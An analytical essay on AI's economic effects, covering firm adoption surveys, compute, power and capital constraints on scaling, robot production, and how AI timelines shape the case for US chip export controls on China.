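Most firms in rich countries now use AI, but most report no effect on productivity or employment. The working paper *Firm Data on AI* surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, including 78% in the United States. Yet 89% said it had not affected their productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

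On average, the executives thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% in three years, or about 0.1% a year, which is close to the pace in Acemoglu's estimate. For 2026 to 2028 they expected a productivity gain of 1.4%, or 2.3% in the United States. Sales per employee is not the same as TFP, but if the executives are right, AI will raise productivity at least twice as much in three years as Acemoglu expected it to in ten. Sixty percent of them still expected no effect, so the other 40% must have expected a gain of about 3.5% on average.

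Many smaller firms also use AI without depending on it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI had risen from 56% in 2024 to 86%, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among those using AI, 93% said it had helped their business and 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Owners who sign up for a bank's training programme are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

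Official figures are much lower. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have recently used AI to produce goods and services. Using their answers, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 employees. Two accounts from August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, report a later rise, with 22% of firms using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question. The 18% dates from around the same time as Mint's 11%, so the two series must measure different things, and the difference between 11% and 22% does not show that AI use doubled.

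Large companies have moved furthest with agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

| Survey | Use of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI*, winter 2025–26 | 69% of firms | 89% saw no effect on productivity |
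| Goldman Sachs small businesses, August 2026 | 86% use it, 15% fully | 84% of users kept the same workforce |
| US Census Bureau, 2026 | 22% of firms, up from 18% | Not part of the question |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 40% of large companies scaling agents, up from 27% | 37% saw some effect on profit, unchanged |

Software shows how heavy use can produce so little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

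The weak-links formula comes close to these numbers. Suppose coding is a third of the work behind a release, as Narayanan estimates, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work is 0.5. With 2.8 times as much code and no change in the other work, releases rise by 27%. The match could be a coincidence, because coding activity is only a rough measure of useful code. It is still the best example of AI multiplying the output of one task while other tasks limit the overall gain.

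### Young workers and AI revenue

Employment among young people is the most disputed sign that AI is already changing the economy. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the gap had reached 19%.

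Karger and colleagues cite several results that complicate this. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable, and Davis found that wages in exposed sectors had not fallen. The gap could still be an early effect of AI, because a manager can stop hiring beginners long before the firm reorganises or produces more. But the Danish result is a strong reason to doubt this, since AI's effects should be largest at the firms that use it most.

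The fast side's best evidence is the revenue of AI companies. Axios's sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, compared with the just over $20 billion that Sherwood News reported for 2025. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies were earning about $135 billion a year from products that hardly existed four years earlier. Customers kept paying and bought more, which is hard to explain if AI is as useless to them as the 89% figure suggests.

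Both facts can be true because $135 billion is just over 0.1% of world output. A small number of heavy users, many of them programmers, can account for that revenue while the typical firm pays for a few subscriptions and notices no effect. The executives in the four-country survey were also describing 2023 to 2025, and much of the revenue came later. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $3.6 trillion in three years, and most executives would almost certainly see an effect. If it levelled off at a few hundred billion dollars, AI would be a large software industry and the economy would look much as the diffusion view expects.

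### Sudden local jumps

Averages may also be a poor guide to the future because adoption has thresholds. Firms ignore a technology until it is good enough to pay for itself. Then many adopt it at about the same time, and the gains in that line of work come quickly and soon end. Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in electrification, and Bartel (2005) in computer-controlled machines.

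In a hypothetical call centre, a person handles an enquiry for $5. An AI agent does it for 50 cents, but each failure costs another $15 to fix.

| Agent's failure rate | Average cost per enquiry | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $5.75 | None |
| 25% | $4.25 | 15% |
| 5% | $1.25 | 75% |

No call centre wants the agent at a 35% failure rate, but all of them do at 25%. The large saving comes later, when failures become rare, which agrees with Jones and Tonetti's finding that the switch itself gains nothing. If failures fell from 25% to 5% within two years, the industry would get most of the benefit in that time and little afterwards. Adoption data collected just before the threshold would have shown almost no users.

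This is a good reason not to infer from slow adoption in 2025 that adoption will be slow in 2030. It doesn't show that output will jump across the whole economy, because that depends on how many industries cross their thresholds at about the same time. Suppose AI eventually cuts costs by 40% in half of the economy. By Acemoglu's equation, output would rise by 20%. That would add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth if industries crossed one after another over 25 years, or about four points if they all crossed within five.

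The generality of AI favours a jump across many industries at once, since a model that becomes more reliable does so for insurers and travel agents alike. Differences in how much failure each industry can tolerate favour a more staggered spread. A call centre can tolerate one failure in four, while a hospital can't tolerate one in a hundred, and the reliability of agents has improved slowly. Firms may also need to reorganise first, as factories did with electricity, and they won't all do so at once. Up to late 2026, software engineering was the clearest case of a line of work that had crossed its threshold for widespread adoption. If a second and third large occupation followed within a year or two, that would be much better evidence of a general jump than another year of growth in coding.

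### Figures that would count against each view

Growth and adoption figures are evidence only about how long capable AI takes to affect the economy, not about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better measure than GDP, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone gains from using them. It takes several years of data to rule out an ordinary recovery from a recession as the cause of a rise.

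The economists in Karger's survey made forecasts that are reasonable benchmarks for AI's spread and its effect on output. They expected total factor productivity to grow 1.2% a year up to 2030, or 2.0% if AI progress was rapid. They also expected the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% by 2030, or 24% with rapid progress.

| Measure | Recent level | Would count against slow diffusion | Would count against a short gap |
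|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP growth, five-year average | 1.0% | Above 2% by the early 2030s | Still about 1% five years after AI can do most office work |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 3% (2024) | Above 24% by 2030 | Below 10% in 2030, although agents are reliable and cheap |
| Firms that see no productivity effect | 89% | Fewer than half by 2029 | Still above 80% in 2030, although most firms use agents |
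| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $135 billion a year | Above $1 trillion a year by 2029 | No growth for two years while models keep improving |

The markers in the last column apply only once someone has shown that AI can do the work, since both sides would predict low adoption of inadequate AI. The markers in the third column don't require this, so the diffusion view could fail its tests sooner.

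Weak links have to be tested differently, because they allow AI to spread widely while output grows slowly. If AI did most cognitive work by 2035 and growth stayed below 4%, that would count for Jones and Tonetti and against Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect growth to take off soon after AI can do remote work. Growth well above 10% before 2040 would exceed what even the computer-industry version of Jones and Tonetti's March model allows.

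## How far chips, power and money limit the pace

Much of the progress that people with short timelines extrapolate came from training models with more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Companies achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Sceptics reply that compute can't indefinitely grow faster than the supply of chips, electricity and financing.

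The combined computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than that because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

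That headroom could disappear quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute in mid-2026, and their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all the world's compute by autumn 2028, about when Alexander expects a worldwide shortage. Under Epoch AI's assumptions of fourfold and threefold growth, they would have about 80% after five years. Once the headroom is gone, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

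The fivefold trend may already have changed. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, by xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and there is little public data on leading companies' models since early 2025.

### Chips and memory

Nearly every advanced AI chip comes from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. AI chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

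Memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, were already limiting AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but almost nobody outside AI was using the memory or packaging, so suppliers had to build new capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that wafers were also scarce by March 2026.

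So far these shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. The market for high-bandwidth memory roughly doubled in 2025, to $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

### Electricity and sites

Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if compute grew fivefold a year, power use would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The largest data centres were approaching one gigawatt in late 2026. At that rate, the power needed for a training run would rise from one gigawatt at the end of 2026 to five by spring 2028 and 45 by the end of 2029.

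In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the power available to one training run in 2030 would be 1–5 gigawatts at a single location or 2–45 gigawatts across several, The Decoder reported. In later work with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts. Companies will therefore probably have to spread their largest runs across several sites.

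AI companies have also gained compute by training for longer, which requires no additional power capacity. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Together, the two rates give 4.6-fold growth a year, nearly the whole fivefold trend in training compute. Once training times stop rising, companies will have to link sites or build data centres faster to sustain that trend.

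Experts disagree about whether power will be the tightest limit. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts of power. It thought power was the most likely of the three to run short, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects processors and memory to be the limit in 2030. He thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, according to a secondhand summary of his view, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*.

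Whether Dylan Patel is right depends partly on how much companies spend. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $1 trillion a year pays for 20 gigawatts. Patel could be right at that level of spending but wrong at $4 trillion a year.

A country can also have enough electricity but too few sites ready to use it. A site needs a large power connection, completed grid work, permits and equipment, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the capacity for the end of 2028 must therefore be under construction by the end of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The delay shows that a physical limit held back spending, but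 not whether chips, buildings or grid connections were late.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, close to the most they can pay for from their own earnings. Their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested in the first nine months of 2025, but only $1.3 billion more in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports a combined third-quarter shortfall of about $45 billion for Google, Meta and Amazon.

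Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results, although Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data centre operators could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would have to borrow the difference, raise it from shareholders or take it from their reserves.

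Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sale, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

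The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, because meeting projected demand could cost almost $7 trillion by 2030. Anthropic's loans are better evidence about 2026 than about 2030. Broadcom's guarantee also moves the risk to a company that depends on the same demand for AI, so a fall in that demand could hurt both the borrower and Broadcom.

### How many more years of fivefold growth?

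A simple calculation shows how soon money would run out. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow by 5/1.49, or 3.4-fold. The number of years until spending reaches a ceiling of C billion dollars is then

n = ln(C/50) / ln(5/1.49)

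The last column of the table repeats the calculation for threefold growth.

| Ceiling on one company's yearly compute spending | Comparison | Years of fivefold growth after 2026 | Years of threefold growth after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | A little less than Amazon's planned investment in 2026 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| $1 trillion | About all the world's AI investment in 2026 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| $10 trillion | Almost a tenth of world output | 4.4 | 7.6 |

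Raising the spending ceiling from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would allow less than two more years of fivefold annual growth. A company could also devote more of its compute to its largest training run. Raising that share from a tenth to half would add one more year, but the company could do this only once.

Spending has so far kept up with the calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The table suggests that neither rate can continue far beyond 2029 unless AI has already made the world economy grow much faster. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about fourfold growth, which would eventually require total AI investment to more than double every year. It expects a slowdown rather than a "wall", because companies would keep adding chips even if they stopped increasing their spending.

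### Forecasts of a slowdown

Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. An increase that large takes eight and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year, and 15 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. But a small fall in error can bring a large gain in useful ability, so his figure is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do a particular job.

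The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow only a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029. Growth that takes about six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25. If AI has not reached the crucial capabilities before the slowdown, the post suggests, they might be decades away. It also expects companies to run out of natural text for training around the same time.

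Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030. It lists the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown as a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. The forecasts therefore differ by only a few years on when growth will slow, a much smaller gap than the one between the short-timelines and economic-diffusion views.

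### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a horizon that had doubled every four months would double about every seven.

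People with short timelines can reply that the critical step may come before a compute shortage slows progress. In the earlier illustration, the horizon reached one working year in July 2028 if it doubled every four months. If the doubling time rose to seven months at the start of 2028, that date would slip only to December 2028. The delay would be much longer in a forecast that requires 20 more doublings for an automated coder, because most of them would come after the slowdown. A compute shortage would therefore push back late forecasts far more than early ones, widening the disagreement between the schools.

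Better algorithms would also let companies do more with each chip. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, slightly above the threefold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. Epoch AI found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, perhaps partly because of better algorithms. If a company stopped increasing its compute budget, its chips would still improve 1.49-fold a year. With algorithms improving 3.5-fold, its effective compute would grow 5.2-fold a year, compared with 17.5-fold when compute itself grows fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 58% of its former pace.

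Erdil argues, however, that better algorithms also depend on compute, so they would come more slowly too. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as compute growth, the same flat budget would reduce AI progress to 25% of its former pace.

Nobody has observed a leading company with a flat supply of compute, so the choice between 58% and 25% rests on indirect evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tested its model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it can't show whether researchers would find fewer improvements with fewer chips. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he could not fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that scarce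 compute would not slow algorithmic progress.

### Robots, factories and experiments

An automated AI researcher would work on a computer, so a shortage of robots would do little to delay it. But the shortage would delay AI's effects on building, farming, manufacturing and much of science, and limit how fast AI could expand the supply of chips and power stations.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current world production of reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even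 if no other industry used any.

Denain and Rivière think that if the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. They base this partly on US production during the Second World War. Annual growth in fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

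Even ten million robots would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Epoch AI estimates that present robots are three to ten times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. At those speeds, ten million of them would do the work of about 2.5 to 8 million people on eight-hour shifts. Epoch AI also finds that most demonstrations use robots trained for a specific task in a specific setting, so the breakthrough in this scenario may be years away.

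Todd (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting car plants. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. If output reached ten million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, it would pass a billion in 2037. So the two estimates are only several years apart once robots can do the work.

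Experiments can be harder to speed up than factories. Robots could run more experiments at once but could not shorten the wait for a drug trial's results. Alexander adds that inventors often need many people to tinker with one generation of technology before they can see how to make the next. He thinks there is a 50% chance that, within ten years of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge work, AI could make a century's technological progress in a year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

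### Signs that a limit is binding

High prices and queues show that demand for compute exceeds supply, but supply may still be growing fast. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the fragments of text that models process) was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Both findings came in a year of record investment.

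To identify which limit is slowing growth, one has to see what stands idle.

| Limit | What would show that it binds | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Powered sites wait for chips, and chip prices rise | Shortages of wafers and memory in March |
| Power and sites | Delivered chips wait for buildings or grid connections | Late capacity at Microsoft, cause unclear |
| Money | Companies cancel orders although chips and sites are available | Falling share prices, but planned investment almost unchanged |

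A slowdown in compute growth would also test the two replies about algorithms. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose that by 2029 the leading companies' training compute is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If algorithms keep improving at 3.5-fold a year, the index should rise by about 11 points a year. A rise of about eight points would mean that algorithmic progress had slowed along with compute growth, as Erdil expects. A rise of 14 points or more would mean that algorithms were improving faster than before even though compute was growing more slowly. That would be the strongest evidence yet for the short-timelines view that AI research can advance faster than the supply of chips.

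## How expected timelines change the case for chip export controls

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or remote computing to named countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Without those chips, Chinese companies can train and run less AI. How much that matters depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage.

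*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, presents the standard argument as two scenarios. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, China won't have time to replace the chips it can't buy, so the controls may preserve an American lead until then. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own advanced chip industry by then. The controls would have cost American companies sales and given China a reason to build that industry sooner.

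Dario Amodei, the best-known supporter of strict controls, expected powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and argued that it could give whichever country had it significant military advantages. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks that denying China chips encourages new competitors in an industry the United States dominates. The chip analyst Dylan Patel accepts parts of both arguments and expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

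Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also tied chip policy to AI timelines in a January 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), they asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. They think superintelligence, if achievable, would be hard for rivals to copy quickly. Because they also think China is racing at full speed, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

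The case for chip export controls depends on more than a short timeline. If a Chinese company could copy an American breakthrough within weeks, controls would not preserve a lead in developing the model, though they could still limit how many copies of it China could run.

It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on getting industries to use AI. China's planners seem to hold a view close to the diffusion view. But several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The government could also change its plans faster than the United States could recover chips already sold.

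### How likely a short timeline has to be

Supporters of controls don't have to think that a short timeline is likely. Suppose that controls bring a benefit B if decisive AI arrives soon and a cost C if it does not, and that p is the chance that it arrives soon. Controls are worthwhile on average if

p > C/(B + C)

If the benefit is ten times the cost, p has to exceed only 9%, but if it is three times the cost, p has to exceed 25%. Toby Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, but his 80% range starts three years from now, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date. That 10% would be just above the 9% threshold.

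The result is only as reliable as the estimate of B. If controls had a 50% chance of preserving the lead, the expected benefit would fall from ten times the cost to five times, and the threshold would rise from 9% to 17%.

Besides lost sales, C includes any added risk of war over Taiwan. ICLE discusses Thompson's argument that controls could increase this risk. TSMC's factories are within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and a war would probably damage them. China would lose much less from that damage if it couldn't buy TSMC's chips, while the United States would still depend on Taiwan for advanced chips and for the ordinary ones in cars and refrigerators. This danger exists on any timeline, but it lasts longer if controls stay in force for decades.

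### Control, diffusion and leverage

In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, drew on dozens of interviews with companies, researchers and officials to describe three strategies for exporting American AI. It found that supporters of the "control" strategy and supporters of the "diffusion" strategy often differ in the timelines they expect. Diffusion here means the spread of American technology to other countries, rather than through firms and households.

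Supporters of export controls want to keep the best chips, the largest data centres and the most capable models within a small group of allies. Many of them expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, so they think even a brief delay to a rival could be worthwhile. They worry about friendly governments as well as China. A government that hosts an American data centre could steal the models in it, or seize the building if it thought a breakthrough was near. Each new country with enough chips to compete would also make it harder for developers to slow down for safety tests.

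Supporters of the diffusion view want the United States to sell its technology widely and quickly. They expect AI to take decades to spread through economies and armies, as electricity did, so they care more about which country uses it best than about which has it first. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British firms. They also think whichever country first supplies a market with cloud computing and AI software will be hard to displace, because switching is costly for customers.

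The British precedent is useful if AI spreads like textile machinery, but it can't show what would happen if a few months' lead were decisive. Not everyone who wants more exports expects long timelines. Carnegie found that most supporters of diffusion were American businesses, which would want foreign customers whatever they thought about AI.

Supporters of leverage would sell chips in return for concessions. A buyer might have to protect models from theft, report AI accidents or stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. American bargaining power will shrink as China makes more chips, so someone with a long timeline who wants concessions should ask for them early.

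### How long each control takes to work

Export controls take time to affect China's AI. A company typically needs 6–12 months to buy and install chips, then another 6–18 months to develop a model with them. A ban on chip sales would therefore take 6–12 months to start limiting how much AI China can run, and one to two and a half years to affect new models. Controls on chipmaking equipment would take perhaps three years to affect chip production and another one or two to affect AI. The delay for controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software would probably fall between those for chips and equipment. These estimates are rough, but the order is fairly certain because equipment has to produce chips before it can affect AI.

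If the United States imposed a new chip ban in January 2027, the ban would affect new Chinese models between early 2028 and mid-2029. That is too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts. New equipment controls would affect China's AI only around 2031, which is still before 2034, Scott Alexander's median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

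Critics cite these delays to argue that export controls are pointless if timelines are very short, because the chips that will matter are already in place. This is a good argument against relying on new chip bans, but the controls imposed in 2022 and 2023 have already affected how many chips China has, and the argument doesn't justify loosening them. Chips sold to China in January 2027 could be running AI there by the end of the year, so someone who expects decisive AI in 2028 has more reason to oppose new sales than to campaign for new equipment controls.

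Limits on remote access can work faster than a ban on sales. Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centres when they could not buy them, and a data centre can cut off a customer without waiting for new equipment. The American rule of November 2026 gives existing data centres 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Longer timelines weaken the case for chip bans but can strengthen the case for equipment controls. Thompson expects a ban on chips to push China into making its own, so he would drop controls on finished chips and tighten controls on the machines needed to make the best ones. He and Amodei disagree more about which products to restrict than about whether to restrict China.

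The table combines these delays with three possible dates. The judgements in the last three columns assume that the aim is to preserve an American lead over China.

| Instrument | Time until it affects China's AI | Decisive AI in about 2 years | In about 8 years | In 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on remote access | Months | The new measure most likely to work in time | Needed to stop companies renting what they can't buy | Little value once China makes enough chips |
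| Ban on chip sales | 6–12 months for running AI, 1–2½ years for new models | Existing bans matter; a new one mostly limits running AI | Strongest case | Weak alone, and may speed up China's industry |
| Limits on memory and design software | Between chips and equipment | Little value if new | Strong case | Useful while China needs foreign suppliers |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | 4–5 years | Almost no value if new | Starts to reduce China's chip supply | Strongest case, unless China develops its own machines |
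| Chip sales in return for concessions | 6–12 months | Risky, because China could use the chips at the critical time | Depends on the concessions | Strongest case while American chips are better |

Experience with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, somewhat supports equipment controls. Although SMIC has none of ASML's most advanced machines, it was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, when the best factories in Taiwan were only a generation or two ahead. According to ICLE, the analyst Gregory Allen found that controls then limited SMIC's production to tens of thousands of wafers a month at the low end, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. So China could still make fairly advanced chips, but the controls limited how many, and AI requires enormous numbers of them.

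### Chips also limit how much AI a country can run

The standard argument is about who builds a powerful model first. Patel and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert emphasize how much the model is used afterwards. Patel says that training a model achieves little by itself, because the economic and military gains come from using it, which takes a lot of compute. Lambert expects that much less AI will run in China if the controls work, even if Chinese companies build or copy equally good models.

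There is still an argument for chip export controls if timelines are long. If the United States and China had the same model but the United States had ten times as much compute, it could run ten times as many AI workers. Those workers might be researchers improving the next model in 2028, or engineers and accountants in 2045.

The case for chip export controls becomes weaker if firms adopt AI slowly. A Chinese hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around AI loses little if chips are scarce in the first two. A shortage matters only when firms want to run more AI than their chips allow. Chinese demand seems to have passed that point already, since Nvidia and AMD asked the US government for permission to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

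A compute advantage also lasts only until China catches up. Suppose the United States starts with ten times China's compute and increases its own compute 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide AI chip sales.

| Yearly growth of China's compute | Years until China catches up |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Never |
| 3-fold | 13 |
| 3.5-fold | 7 |
| 4-fold | 5 |

Someone who expects decisive AI in 2034 could think that export controls will stay effective long enough, or that they will fail several years too soon, depending on how fast they expect China's chip industry to grow. That growth depends on factories and machines, and AI forecasters have no special expertise in those.

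China could also get more out of the chips it has. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that seemed to match one of OpenAI's, although it had trained the model on Nvidia chips with deliberately reduced communication speeds. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. The investor Nat Friedman asked whether Chinese companies simply learn to do more with less because of sanctions.

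ICLE responds that engineers who spend their time working around a shortage can't spend it on something else. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Once DeepSeek publishes its efficient methods, other companies can also copy them, and a company with ten times as many chips could gain more from them. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that export controls don't stop Chinese AI, but it does little to show that they have no effect.

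### The case for loosening controls

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still could not buy. A Brookings article defended the decision in February 2026, mainly on the grounds that superintelligence was not close. It argued that scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that future progress would come from useful applications. On this view, strict controls would sacrifice the world's largest chip market to protect a lead that would not be decisive.

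Results from later in 2026 contradict the claim of a plateau. The longest time horizon METR had measured at least tripled within months, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. OpenAI's agents also improved at the company's own research tasks, so Ramez Naam's doubts about benchmarks aren't enough to support the claim.

The argument was also incomplete before those results appeared. Even if progress does come from applications, companies need chips to run them, so controls could still limit how much China gains.

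A better case for selling H200s is compatible with rapid AI progress. Controls restrict quantities, so selling a limited number of older chips need not remove the American lead. If Chinese developers keep writing software for American chips, they will keep relying on a supply that the United States can cut off later. Sales could also take customers from Huawei, leaving it with less money and experience for improving its own chips. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Washington could keep its controls on chipmaking equipment throughout to keep Chinese alternatives scarce.

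The case for selling chips to China is strongest for someone with a timeline of ten years or more, because it gives up some compute now in return for slower growth of China's own chip industry later. But according to Brookings, China set conditions on H200 imports to protect its push for self-reliance, so the sales may not slow that push much. They may also have little effect if Chinese companies want more chips than all suppliers can provide, because Huawei could then sell everything it makes even with Nvidia competing.

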